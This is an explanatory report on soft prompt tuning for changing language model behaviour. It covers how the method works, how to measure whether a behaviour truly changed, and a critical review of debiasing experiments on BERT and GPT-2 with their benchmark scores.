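# Soft prompt tuning for changing model behaviour: when it works and how it fails

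## What a soft prompt is and how its effect is measured

A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors placed before a language model's input to change its output, while the model's own weights stay fixed. It does the same job as a written instruction such as "answer politely", but its values are found by training and usually don't correspond to any words. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced the method as a way to adapt one large model to many tasks by training only a small number of parameters for each.

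Researchers have since used soft prompts to change a model's behaviour as well as to perform tasks. They have trained them to make a model's output less biased, bring its answers closer to the cultural values of a given population, make it score texts as human raters would, and make it refuse harmful requests. The method is practical because one copy of the model serves every purpose, each behaviour is stored in a small file, and removing the file restores the original model exactly. Establishing that the behaviour has changed is harder, because training only lowers a number computed on example texts, and that number can fall without the behaviour changing. Users also have to choose the vectors' starting values, when to stop training, and how much effort to spend searching for good settings.

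### From words to vectors

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row for each vocabulary entry. Each row is a token's embedding, a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. An input x of n tokens thus becomes n vectors, e₁ to eₙ. Successive layers of the network transform these vectors, and the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. A frozen model is one whose weights, including the embedding matrix, stay fixed during training.

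A soft prompt P consists of T further vectors, v₁ to v_T, each of width d so that it fits where an embedding fits. The first layer of the model receives the sequence

(v₁, …, v_T, e₁, …, eₙ)

and the network processes all of it as it would process ordinary text. Each of the added vectors is a virtual token. It affects what follows through attention, the operation by which each layer mixes information from other positions into the current one. A real token can only be one of the rows in the embedding matrix, whereas a virtual token can be any point in the d-dimensional space, including points far from every word. This freedom is what allows training to adjust a soft prompt smoothly, a little at a time. It is also the reason why a person cannot simply read one.

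### One training step

Training needs pairs of an input x and a wanted answer y. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, for example, trained soft prompts to make models rate chatbot replies as human annotators had rated them. There x contains the rating instructions and the chatbot's reply, and y is a single digit from 1 to 5 followed by a marker that ends the answer. The loss for one such pair is

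L(P) = −Σ log p(yₜ | P, x, y before t)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. At each position in the answer, one takes the probability that the model gives to the correct token, given the soft prompt, the input and the correct tokens so far. The loss adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and reverses the sign. If the correct digit has a probability of 0.2, it contributes 1.61 to the loss (with natural logarithms); at a probability of 0.8 it contributes only 0.22. The virtual tokens and the tokens of x contribute nothing of their own, since the loss counts only the answer.

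A training step begins with a forward pass. The program looks up the embeddings of x, puts the current soft prompt in front of them, runs the sequence through the model and computes the loss, usually over a small batch of examples. It then works backwards through every layer to compute the gradient, which gives, for each number in P, how steeply the loss rises or falls as that number increases. In the simplest form of gradient descent, the program moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes the next batch.

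The calculation passes through all of the model's layers, but the update changes only P. Even after thousands of steps, the weights, the embedding matrix and the words of the input are unchanged. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple who trained soft prompts for models that take in both images and text, reports that training few numbers does not save memory in proportion, because the frozen model's intermediate values fill most of the memory during training.

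### How small it is

Ten virtual tokens, each made of 4,096 trained numbers, have 40,960 in total. That is about 0.0005% of the number of frozen weights in a model with 8 billion.

Some published soft prompts are larger than this example and others are smaller. Janusko and colleagues tried 4, 8, 16 and 32 virtual tokens and settled on 32. The Carnegie Mellon and Apple researchers needed only one to three for an 8-billion-parameter model of width 4,096, which is 4,096 to 12,288 numbers and a file of 18 to 50 kilobytes. A soft prompt therefore takes almost no storage space, but each virtual token lengthens the input that the model has to process on every use. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) lists this among the method's drawbacks.

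### Neighbouring methods

Prompt tuning trains a soft prompt at the model's input layer only. Prefix tuning, as in Li and Liang's *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), trains extra vectors for every layer, so each layer's attention can use trained values directly, and the number of trained values grows with the number of layers. Authors do not always follow this distinction. Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, use "soft prompt" and "prefix" interchangeably for vectors that enter only at the input layer.

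A text prompt, or hard prompt, is an instruction in ordinary words. People can read and edit it, and it works on any model that accepts text, but improving it means trying different wordings, because words can't be adjusted in small numerical steps.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes the computation inside the model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) keep an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and add to it the product BA of two much thinner trained matrices. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and thin matrices of rank 4, this means training 32,768 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Users can merge the product into the weights after training, so LoRA, unlike a soft prompt, adds nothing to the input length or running time.

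A steering vector acts on the model's internal activations, the intermediate values between its layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the common method, in which one runs the model on pairs of texts that do and do not show a behaviour, takes the mean difference between the two sets of activations, and adds that difference back during use at a chosen strength. This method needs no gradient descent, and the strength can be adjusted afterwards, whereas a soft prompt has no such setting. A soft prompt is also more limited than LoRA in what it can change, because vectors in front of the input can add to an attention block's output but, according to Gadesha's IBM explainer *What is prompt tuning?*, cannot fundamentally alter the attention patterns that the model has already learned.

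### Starting values, settings and stopping

Initialisation sets the values of the virtual tokens before training starts. The simplest method uses random numbers, and the usual alternative copies the embeddings of chosen words. Janusko and colleagues initialised the soft prompt with the embeddings of a sentence asking for a rating from 1 to 5, repeating or truncating the sentence to fit. Training then changes the copied values just as it would change random ones.

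A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training begins, such as the number of virtual tokens, the learning rate (which scales the size of each update) or the number of passes through the training data. Soft prompt tuning is sensitive to these settings. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* identifies the learning rate in particular as a cause of training runs that fail to converge, and Li and Liang found the same for prefixes when they trained the vectors directly.

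A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting values and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different soft prompts, which can behave quite differently. With ten training images per task, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports a spread of 20 to 28% in the results across seeds. A modest improvement in a single run is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

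Early stopping means ending training by a rule instead of after a fixed number of steps. Usually, training stops when the loss no longer improves on held-out data, examples that the training steps do not use. This is meant to avoid overfitting, where the soft prompt fits the training examples at the expense of other inputs. The rule can equally well use a direct score of the behaviour, and the choice between the two matters a good deal.

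### Four measurements

Showing that a soft prompt changed a model's behaviour requires four measurements, each of which should compare the model with and without the soft prompt.

The training objective, here the loss L(P), is the quantity that training lowers or raises, and it shows whether the optimisation worked. If the loss never fell, the run failed, and we can't yet tell what a better-trained soft prompt could do. A fall in the loss shows only that the soft prompt fits its training examples.

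The next step is to measure the target behaviour itself on unseen inputs, for example the share of harmful requests that the model refuses or the agreement between its ratings and people's. Loss is a poor substitute, even on held-out data. When the Carnegie Mellon and Apple researchers compared five initialisations on nine object-detection datasets, one reached the lowest held-out loss on all nine but had the best or joint best detection score on only two. They advise choosing between soft prompts by a task score.

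Test data must also play no part in choosing the settings. The same researchers searched for hyperparameters on a second model, Gemma-4-12B, by comparing candidates on a few held-out examples. On those examples, the winning candidates beat their controls by an average of 11.0 points (on a scale of 0 to 100). On fresh test data, they beat the frozen model by an average of only 0.8 points and did worse than it on three of the eight datasets in the average. Keeping the best of many settings selects partly for luck, and measuring how much requires data that was not used in the search.

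Measuring the same behaviour in a second, independent way helps to detect a soft prompt that has only adapted to one test. The second measure might use a different dataset, a different question format or a panel of human readers. Janusko and colleagues trained models to rate toxicity using online shopping conversations, then tested them on ToxiGen, a collection of isolated statements with human toxicity scores. ToxiGen's statements are not about shopping, and its scale runs in the opposite direction from theirs. A suitable outside dataset is not always available, and they found none for the other two qualities their models rated, bias and personalisation.

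The last thing to measure is the effect on the model's other abilities, because an intervention that changes one behaviour often changes others. Most of the systematic evidence comes from steering vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were common, and the effect of steering one behaviour on a second often differed from the reverse effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 methods affected fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to attempts to bypass safety training. Methods that produced the target behaviour more strongly generally did more damage elsewhere. The 23 methods included text prompts and LoRA but not soft prompts, so these results are a reason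 to check soft prompts for side effects, but they don't show how large those effects would be.

Measured forgetting depends on whether the soft prompt is attached during the test. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports "zero forgetting" for soft prompts, while the LoRA version with the same detection score lost 35% of the base model's accuracy at answering questions about images. Forgetting is zero because the researchers remove the soft prompt for every other task, which leaves the original model unchanged. This is a real advantage for someone who wants to use the same model for detection at some times and question answering at others. But a soft prompt meant to make a chatbot less biased has to stay attached in every conversation, so the relevant figure is the model's performance with the soft prompt attached.

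Random soft prompts are a useful control, because any unfamiliar vectors in front of the input, even untrained ones, disturb the output somewhat. Janusko and colleagues tested soft prompts of random numbers, with ten seeds each, and some of these beat a frozen model that had been using the rating scale badly. Without such a control, researchers could easily credit training with a gain that a random disturbance could also have produced.

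### Success, no change and adverse shift

These measurements separate three outcomes. A soft prompt succeeds if the target behaviour moves in the wanted direction on unseen inputs by more than the spread between seeds, the independent measure moves with it, and the model's other abilities hold up. The outcome is no change if the behaviour stays within the spread between seeds, however far the loss has fallen. An improvement on one test that the independent measure does not confirm also counts as no change, at least until someone finds out why the two differ. An adverse shift is a move away from the target, or damage to something else that the model did well. For example, a soft prompt that halves biased answers but ruins the model's arithmetic has caused an adverse shift.

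The loss can fall without the behaviour improving. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company wants its assistant to stop endorsing customers' false statements. It collects true and false statements and writes a 20-token reply to each, consisting of the same 19-token courteous opening in the house style and then the word "right" or "wrong". Before training, the frozen model gives each opening token a probability of 0.25 and, when the statement is false, gives "wrong" a probability of 0.10. The loss on a false statement is then 19 × 1.39 for the opening plus 2.30 for the verdict, or about 28.6. Training raises the probability of each opening token to 0.90 but leaves the probability of "wrong" at 0.10. The loss is now 19 × 0.105 plus 2.30, or about 4.3, a fall of 85%.

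The assistant endorses false statements as often as before, but its replies are more polite. Held-out loss would not reveal the problem, because the held-out replies begin with the same 19 tokens and their loss falls too. An early-stopping rule based on that loss would let training continue because the loss would keep improving. To detect the problem, the company would have to count how often the assistant endorses false statements it did not see in training. That count would show that the soft prompt had made no difference.

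In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, a soft prompt reached a low loss but made a robot-control model's behaviour worse. The researchers gave the frozen model a soft prompt for each of three kitchen tasks and trained it on ten demonstrations per task. On two tasks that the frozen model could barely do, success rose from 5.0% to 23.3% and 31.7%. On the third, opening a drawer, the soft prompt fitted its demonstrations as closely as on the other tasks, but success fell from 30.0% to 21.7%. When the researchers stopped the same training at 750 steps instead of 2,000, success rose to 45.0%. They conclude that the fully trained soft prompt had replaced a competent behaviour with an overfitted one. However, each version had only 60 trials, so the fall is from 18 successes to 13, which chance alone could produce. The 27 successes after early stopping are a larger difference,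 but the researchers picked the stopping point from trials with a single seed before repeating the run with three.

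## Soft prompts trained to reduce social bias

Language models learn social stereotypes from their training text. In a sentence about a nurse, for example, a model may give "she" a much higher probability than "he". Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups trained soft prompts to weaken such associations. They used small models, mainly BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). GPT-2 predicts the next token, as today's chatbots do, while BERT fills in missing words from the text on both sides. The versions used have 110 to 335 million weights, so the results are a poor guide to how well soft prompts would debias a current model. The experiments are still useful because they compare different losses, training texts and tests, and show that soft prompts can make bias considerably worse.

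### ADEPT's two-part loss

*ADEPT* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) includes a measure of bias in the loss, whereas the training described so far raises the probability of example text. It keeps BERT-large frozen and trains 40 virtual tokens, which together have 1.97 million parameters. Forty vectors at the input layer would have only 40,960, since BERT-large has a width of 1,024. The 1.97 million total matches two vectors per virtual token in each of the model's 24 layers, so ADEPT is a form of prefix tuning, although the paper calls it prompt tuning.

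The method uses a list of neutral words, such as "science" and "ambitious", which should not lean towards any group. It also uses lists of matching words for each group, such as "uncle", "father" and "brother" for men and "aunt", "mother" and "sister" for women. The researchers collected sentences containing these words from news commentary, 20,710 for the neutral words and 44,683 for each gender. During training, the program runs such sentences through the model with the soft prompt attached and records the model's internal vector for each listed word. It then averages the vectors of all the male words to get one vector for the male group, and does the same for the female words.

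For each group a, the program then converts the distances between the group's vector and the neutral words into shares that add up to 1. The share of a neutral word n is

p(n | a) = exp(−‖eₐ − eₙ‖² / 2ρ²) / Σₘ exp(−‖eₐ − eₘ‖² / 2ρ²)

where the sum runs over all neutral words m. The constant ρ, which the researchers set to 15, controls how quickly a share shrinks with distance. A neutral word close to the group's vector gets a large share, and a distant one gets a small share. The bias term compares the resulting lists of shares, P, between groups:

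L_bias = Σ JS(P₁ ‖ P₂), summed over all pairs of groups

JS stands for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two lists of probabilities lie from their average and is zero when they are identical. Suppose there are only two neutral words, "engineer" and "nurse". If their shares are 0.7 and 0.3 for the male group but 0.3 and 0.7 for the female group, the divergence is 0.082 (with natural logarithms). If training brings both groups to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence falls to zero, even though "engineer" still has the larger share. The bias term therefore requires each neutral word to have the same share for men as for women, but doesn't require all neutral words to be equally close to a group.

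The complete loss is

L = L_bias + λ L_representation

The second term uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much BERT-large's internal vectors differ when it processes the same sentences with and without the soft prompt. This divergence is also zero when the two agree. The researchers set the weight λ to 7/3.

Yang, Yu and colleagues report no experiment that removes either term, but the formulas show what each would do alone. With only the bias term, the soft prompt could reach zero loss by giving every word the same internal vector. All the shares would then match, but the model could no longer distinguish between words. The researchers similarly remark that a model with random weights should be completely unbiased. With only the representation term, a soft prompt that did nothing would already have the lowest possible loss, and the stereotypes would remain.

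### How CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet score a model

Most of these experiments measure bias with two collections of examples written by North American crowd workers. One of them, CrowS-Pairs, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. An invented example is "Women are bad at reading maps" and "Men are bad at reading maps". If the model gives the first sentence a log-probability of −21.3 and the second −22.0, after an adjustment for how common the differing words are, the pair counts as stereotyped because the first value is higher. If a soft prompt changes the values to −21.7 and −21.6, the second is higher and the pair no longer counts as stereotyped.

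The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyping sentence a higher probability than the other sentence, and the ideal is 50. The size of the difference doesn't affect the score, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. CrowS-Pairs has 262 pairs on gender, 516 on race and only 105 on religion, so a changed result on one religion pair moves the religion score by almost one percentage point.

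StereoSet adds a third option that makes no sense. For "My aunt is very ___", the options might be "emotional", "logical" and "triangular". The stereotype score again compares the first two. A separate language score gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one, with an ideal of 100. StereoSet's combined score, called icat, is

icat = language score × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

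where s is the stereotype score. It reaches 100 only when the language score is 100 and the stereotype score is 50.

The language score matters because damage alone can push the stereotype score towards 50. A model that chose at random would pick the stereotype half the time, which gives a perfect stereotype score. But it would also pick "triangular" half the time, so its language score and combined score would both be 50, and an ordinary biased model has a much higher combined score. CrowS-Pairs has no third option, so it can't detect this damage on its own.

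A score of 50 doesn't prove that a model is unbiased, even if the model has good language ability. A model with strong stereotypes in half of the examples and equally strong reversed ones in the other half would also score 50. *PEFTDebias* (Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal, 2023) warns that tests of this kind can show that a model is biased but not that it is unbiased.

### ADEPT's results

Yang, Yu and colleagues used a filtered version of StereoSet to compare ADEPT with the original BERT-large, with full fine-tuning on the same loss, and with DPCE, an earlier fine-tuning method designed to remove all gender information from neutral words.

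| Score | Original | DPCE | Fine-tuning on ADEPT's loss | ADEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs gender, stereotype | 55.7 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 48.9 |
| StereoSet gender, stereotype | 59.7 | 59.7 | 57.1 | 56.0 |
| StereoSet gender, language | 86.3 | 84.4 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| StereoSet overall, stereotype | 58.2 | 51.5 | 57.7 | 55.4 |
| StereoSet overall, language | 84.2 | 58.0 | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| StereoSet overall, combined | 70.3 | 56.3 | 71.4 | 74.8 |

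DPCE shows that a good stereotype score can be misleading. Its overall stereotype score of 51.5 is the closest to the ideal, but its language score fell from 84.2 to 58.0, not far above chance. ADEPT reduced the stereotype score less but kept the language score almost unchanged. Both benchmarks show less gender bias with ADEPT, which makes a real improvement more likely. The StereoSet evidence is limited, however, because the gender part had only 149 examples after filtering, so ADEPT's drop from 59.7 to 56.0 amounts to about five examples.

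A third test, SEAT, gave mixed results. It measures how strongly a model's internal vectors associate male and female words with topics such as career and family, and an effect size of zero is best. ADEPT reduced the effect size from 0.37 to 0.12 for career and family. For mathematics and the arts, pulling the groups together overshot zero and changed the effect size from 0.42 to −0.57, a larger association in the opposite direction.

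The researchers also fine-tuned the debiased model on four language tasks. Accuracy rose slightly on three. The fourth was a small set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Accuracy on it fell from 53.5% to 47.9% when the researchers trained only the model's weights, but rose to 56.3% when they also trained the soft prompt.

These scores come from two versions of the ADEPT soft prompt. Yang, Yu and colleagues used one trained for 500 steps for CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and one trained for 10 passes through the data for SEAT and the language tasks. They explain that the first two tests rely on BERT's original word-prediction layer, so they chose the version that had changed the model least. That may well be sensible, but neither version has a full set of results, so readers can't tell whether the 500-step soft prompt would do as well on SEAT, or whether the longer training would have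 lowered StereoSet's language score.

### Swapping the groups in the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation rebalances the training text and keeps the ordinary loss. For each training sentence that mentions a group, it adds a copy with the group words swapped. For example, it adds "She is a doctor" to match "He is a doctor", so the model sees "doctor" equally often with both pronouns. With three groups, the swap must be consistent across the sentence and keep different groups distinct. "The rabbi visited the church" can become "The imam visited the synagogue", but not "The imam visited the mosque", which would replace both religions with Islam.

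Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, used such text to compare prompt tuning with prefix tuning, full fine-tuning and adapters, which are small trained networks inserted into each layer of a frozen model. They applied all four methods to BERT (about 110 million weights) and GPT-2 (about 124 million), training for two passes over a sample of English Wikipedia with swapped copies added.

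The soft prompt for gender bias had 16 virtual tokens, or 12,288 parameters, while prefix tuning and adapters each had about 300,000. Sixteen tokens were not enough for race and religion, and the researchers tried between 48 and 384. Each trained model's score below is the average of five runs with different seeds. Each cell shows the stereotype score on CrowS-Pairs, followed by the score on StereoSet.

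| Model and bias | Frozen model | Prompt tuning | Prefix tuning | Adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 57.25 / 60.28 | 57.56 / 58.07 | 53.59 / 57.82 | 51.68 / 56.04 | 56.11 / 56.43 |
| GPT-2, gender | 56.87 / 62.65 | 54.12 / 61.30 | 54.73 / 61.35 | 52.29 / 60.33 | 55.88 / 61.88 |
| BERT, race | 62.33 / 57.03 | 58.25 / 58.17 | 57.44 / 56.95 | 57.20 / 59.10 | 57.65 / 57.67 |
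| GPT-2, race | 59.69 / 58.90 | 58.76 / 57.72 | 59.61 / 57.53 | 61.28 / 57.77 | 60.04 / 56.68 |
| BERT, religion | 62.86 / 59.70 | 83.05 / 60.07 | 72.76 / 60.61 | 68.00 / 58.93 | 65.33 / 60.76 |
| GPT-2, religion | 62.86 / 63.26 | 58.29 / 64.89 | 60.95 / 65.16 | 62.10 / 62.05 | 54.86 / 64.36 |

Adapters reduced gender bias the most on both models. Prompt tuning matched prefix tuning on GPT-2 with one twenty-fourth as many trained parameters, but it did not lower the CrowS-Pairs score on BERT. Xie and Lukasiewicz relate this difference to the fact that GPT-2 works by continuing text from left to right and BERT does not. Lester and colleagues had found that prompt tuning worked better on another model, T5, after extra training on continuing text in this way.

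The results for race and religion were weaker. Prompt tuning lowered both of GPT-2's race scores, but only by about a point each. BERT's race score improved on CrowS-Pairs but got slightly worse on StereoSet. GPT-2's religion scores also moved in opposite directions. These last two results don't count as successful debiasing if a second, independent measure has to confirm the improvement.

### Religion and BERT: the worst result

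Prompt tuning had its worst result on BERT for religion. Training against religious bias made the model much more biased on CrowS-Pairs, where its score rose from 62.86 to 83.05. It favoured the stereotyping sentence in about 87 of the 105 pairs, up from 66. The standard deviation across seeds was only 1.85 points, so an unlucky run can't explain the increase. The StereoSet score barely changed, from 59.70 to 60.07.

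Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest that the weak results on race and religion in general come from the word lists. Their gender list has more than 50 pairs, while the race and religion lists each have six sets of three words. Some words are also ambiguous. For example, "black" and "white" usually describe colours rather than people, so swapping them can produce sentences that make no sense and have nothing to do with bias.

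This explanation is plausible but incomplete. All four methods used the same faulty text, but full fine-tuning raised BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for religion by only 2.5 points, compared with 20.2 for prompt tuning. On GPT-2, every method lowered the CrowS-Pairs score with the same religious word list. Something about combining BERT with a long soft prompt must have added to the increase. The soft prompt for religion had 384 virtual tokens, which left only 128 of BERT's 512 input tokens for text, but the researchers didn't test whether the prompt's length was the cause.

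Xie and Lukasiewicz's method for choosing the learning rate could not have caught the rise in the stereotype score. They tried seven rates, from 0.5 down to 0.0000005, and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text, reasoning that a low loss on balanced text should indicate both little bias and good language ability. This worked for language ability. With the religion soft prompt, BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, fell from 6.17 to 5.48, but its stereotype score rose by 20 points. Ranking the learning rates by a stereotype score on separate examples would at least have shown that something was wrong.

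The search had another weakness on GPT-2. For both race and religion, it selected a prompt tuning learning rate of 0.5, the highest value tested, so the best rate may have been higher. The race runs were stable, but perplexity in the religion runs averaged 43.2 with a standard deviation of 17.8 across seeds. At least one of those soft prompts must have damaged the model's language ability far more than the others.

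The length of the training examples also affected the outcome. In a side experiment on GPT-2 and gender, the researchers trained on Wikipedia text split into single sentences and then into blocks of 1,024 tokens. With single sentences, prompt tuning lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 56.87 to 52.29. With long blocks, that score stayed at 56.87 and the StereoSet score rose from 62.65 to 63.37. The researchers suspect that the loss, which averages over all tokens in an example, gives too little weight to the few swapped words in a long block. The courteous openings in the earlier example of a company's assistant reduce the weight of the one important word in the same way. Each figure comes from one run, but the gap between the CrowS-Pairs scores for sentences and blocks is wide compared with the spread of 1.1 points across seeds in the main experiment.

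Most of the other abilities that Xie and Lukasiewicz tested held up. They tested factual knowledge with the gender soft prompts, counting an answer as correct if the right word was among the model's ten most likely completions. With prompt tuning, BERT's accuracy fell most on facts about people's lives and similar relations, from 28.7% to 23.2%. On another set of questions, it rose by 2.3 points. They attribute such gains to training on Wikipedia text, which is full of facts.

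SelfDebias, which requires no training, did better than prompt tuning on religion. It uses a written description of a bias to find the words that would become more likely if the model were biased, then lowers their probabilities. On StereoSet's religion examples, it achieved a combined score of 72.0 with BERT and 70.7 with GPT-2. By the same formula, prompt tuning scored 66.9 and 63.7, below the frozen models' 67.8 and 66.9. SelfDebias does not depend on lists of matching words, so its higher scores are consistent with the suspicion that the lists contributed to prompt tuning's poor results.

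### Training the two versions of a sentence to match

Training on swapped text usually just makes both versions of a sentence equally common and relies on the ordinary loss, without directly training the model to produce the same result for both. *Co2PT* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added a loss term that compares the two versions. It trained soft prompts for particular tasks, such as judging how similar two sentences are, with 20 virtual tokens in every layer of BERT. This is again prefix tuning in this report's terminology.

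Their loss is the task's own loss plus a contrastive term with weight α:

L = L_task + α L_contrast

L_contrast = −log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ′)/τ) ]

Here hᵢ is the model's internal representation of a sentence such as "The man is playing the piano", and hᵢ′ is its representation of the same sentence with "woman" in place of "man". Each is combined with the representation of the soft prompt. The function sim measures their similarity, and the constant τ controls how sharply the term distinguishes between similar sentences. The numerator grows as the two representations become more similar. The denominator includes the swapped versions of all the other sentences in the batch, so the term also pushes the representations of unrelated sentences apart.

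This second effect helps prevent the collapse that ADEPT prevents with its representation term. If every sentence in a batch of 32 pairs had the same representation, the fraction would be 1/32 and the loss would be 3.47, well above its minimum of nearly zero. The soft prompt therefore has to make the representations of "man" and "woman" sentences similar while keeping sentences about playing the piano distinct from those about walking a dog.

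Dong and colleagues measured bias with pairs of sentences such as "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking". The model rates how similar each is to "A nurse is walking", and an unbiased model should give both the same rating. With a soft prompt trained only for the task, the average gap between the two ratings was 0.321, larger than for a fully fine-tuned BERT. The complete method reduced the gap to 0.058. The correlation with human similarity ratings hardly changed, at 0.884 instead of 0.889.

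They also tested the parts separately, which ADEPT's inventors did not do. Adding swapped sentences without the contrastive term reduced the gap only to 0.291. Using a contrastive term without swapped sentences, by matching two slightly different encodings of the same sentence, reduced it to 0.161. Most of the benefit therefore came from the contrastive term, but the two parts together worked much better than either alone. Lower values of α weakened the effect, which shows that the behaviour responds to the term meant to control it.

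On a second task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The woman ate a bagel" neither implies nor rules out "The nurse ate a bagel", so the right answer is "neutral", as it is for every pair in the test. The share of neutral answers rose from 81.2% with task training alone to 96.5%. However, a model that always answered "neutral" would score perfectly on this test. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 89.8% to 88.6%, which is too small a drop for the model to be answering "neutral" indiscriminately, but it may have become slightly more likely to give that answer.

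The benefit was smaller on the third task, identifying people's occupations from short biographies. One measure of the difference in accuracy between men and women fell from 3.17 to 2.54. Another, which gives more weight to occupations with large differences, fell from 0.129 to 0.123, still above the 0.119 of a fully fine-tuned BERT. Dong and colleagues averaged three runs for each result and kept the version of each soft prompt that did best on held-out task data. They didn't use bias to choose the version, but it still fell because the loss included it throughout training.

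### A different text, a different verdict on BERT

Agarwal and colleagues got a much better result from prompt tuning on BERT than Xie and Lukasiewicz had. Both groups used swapped text, but Agarwal and colleagues took theirs from the kind of material in which they wanted to reduce bias, which for gender was a collection of biographies. The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 57.25 to 51.91 and the StereoSet score from 60.03 to 56.64, the best results among the four small-scale methods they compared. The language score barely changed, from 85.68 to 85.54.

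The two studies started from the same CrowS-Pairs score for BERT, so their opposite conclusions about prompt tuning must come from differences in training. The training text is an obvious possible cause, because biographies are full of pronouns and occupations, while many Wikipedia sentences contain neither. Training settings may also have differed, and no study has varied the text alone to test this.

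For race, the material came from a collection of hate speech, and the result resembled the earlier one. The CrowS-Pairs score improved strongly, from 62.33 to 52.62, but the StereoSet score moved slightly further from 50, from 57.06 to 58.78. A researcher who used only CrowS-Pairs would have reported a clear success. Two separate studies found the same disagreement, which suggests that it has more to do with the benchmarks than with chance.

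Agarwal and colleagues then tested whether the soft prompt would protect a model against bias during later training. They attached it to BERT and kept it fixed while fine-tuning the model's own weights on a task, the reverse of usual soft prompt tuning. In the occupation task, the gender gap fell from 13.05 with fine-tuning alone to 11.98 with the soft prompt, and accuracy dropped by 0.2 points. In hate-speech detection, the excess of false alarms on texts that mention racial groups fell from 1.01 to 0.54, but F1, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, dropped by 1.6 points.

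The reduction in bias carried over poorly to other datasets. A soft prompt trained on biographies raised the share of correct answers in the test with neutral answers from 2% to 21%, far below the ideal of 100%. On a second hate-speech dataset, the excess of false alarms stayed at 0.34. Training had evidently captured something about gender and occupations that was useful elsewhere, but it didn't make the model treat groups equally in general.

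### Training text written by ChatGPT

Another language model could also supply better training text. In *ChatGPT Based Data Augmentation for Improved Parameter-Efficient Debiasing of LLMs*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for sentences that contradict stereotypes, such as one about a cheerleader who is the best student in her calculus class. They trained adapters, not soft prompts, on sets of 500 such sentences and took their figures for prompt tuning from Xie and Lukasiewicz. Their improvements therefore don't show that soft prompts reduce bias.

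The study helps to explain the failure on religion. BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for religion had risen from 62.86 to 68.00 with adapters trained on swapped Wikipedia text, but it fell to 59.36 with adapters trained on ChatGPT's general sentences. The language score dropped from 84.17 to 82.28 with the ChatGPT sentences, whereas it had risen slightly, to 84.45, with the Wikipedia text. Both studies used adapters, so the change of text is the most likely reason the stereotype score fell instead of rising, although Han and colleagues also used a learning rate fifty times smaller.

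Han and colleagues also changed the loss. For BERT, it counted only the word that contradicts the stereotype, such as "calculus" in the cheerleader example, which avoids the dilution that Xie and Lukasiewicz suspected in long blocks of text. This makes the training more similar to StereoSet, where the model also has to choose a single word about a member of a group. Han and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT had reproduced the test examples and found no more overlap than with an unrelated dataset, apart from group names. They acknowledge that some alignment with the tests may remain.

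### Larger models and text prompts

All the soft-prompt scores above come from BERT and GPT-2. The largest model in the ChatGPT study was a LLaMA with 3 billion weights, but the researchers trained adapters for it, not soft prompts. These experiments therefore don't show whether a soft prompt can reduce stereotypes in a current chatbot, which has already been trained extensively on how to behave.

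In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied soft prompts to bias in predictions made from tables of personal data, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They tuned a soft prompt with an additional loss term for group fairness, which means equitable outcomes across groups. ADEPT also puts its goal into the loss, but its goal concerns associations between words rather than decisions about people, so success at one wouldn't guarantee success at the other.

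For larger chat models, there is more evidence about text prompts than soft prompts. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested written instructions against bias on Llama2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-Turbo, all of which are now old. They did not test soft prompts, but their experiments show another way a bias score can improve while the model gets worse.

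The test, BBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In some, the text does not contain enough information, and the right answer is "unknown". In others, the text makes the answer clear. For the clear questions, the bias score is

s = 2 × (biased answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

and the ideal is zero. Answers of "unknown" drop out of the calculation, although they are wrong for these questions. If a model answered "unknown" 90 times out of 100 and split the other ten evenly between biased and unbiased answers, it would have a perfect bias score.

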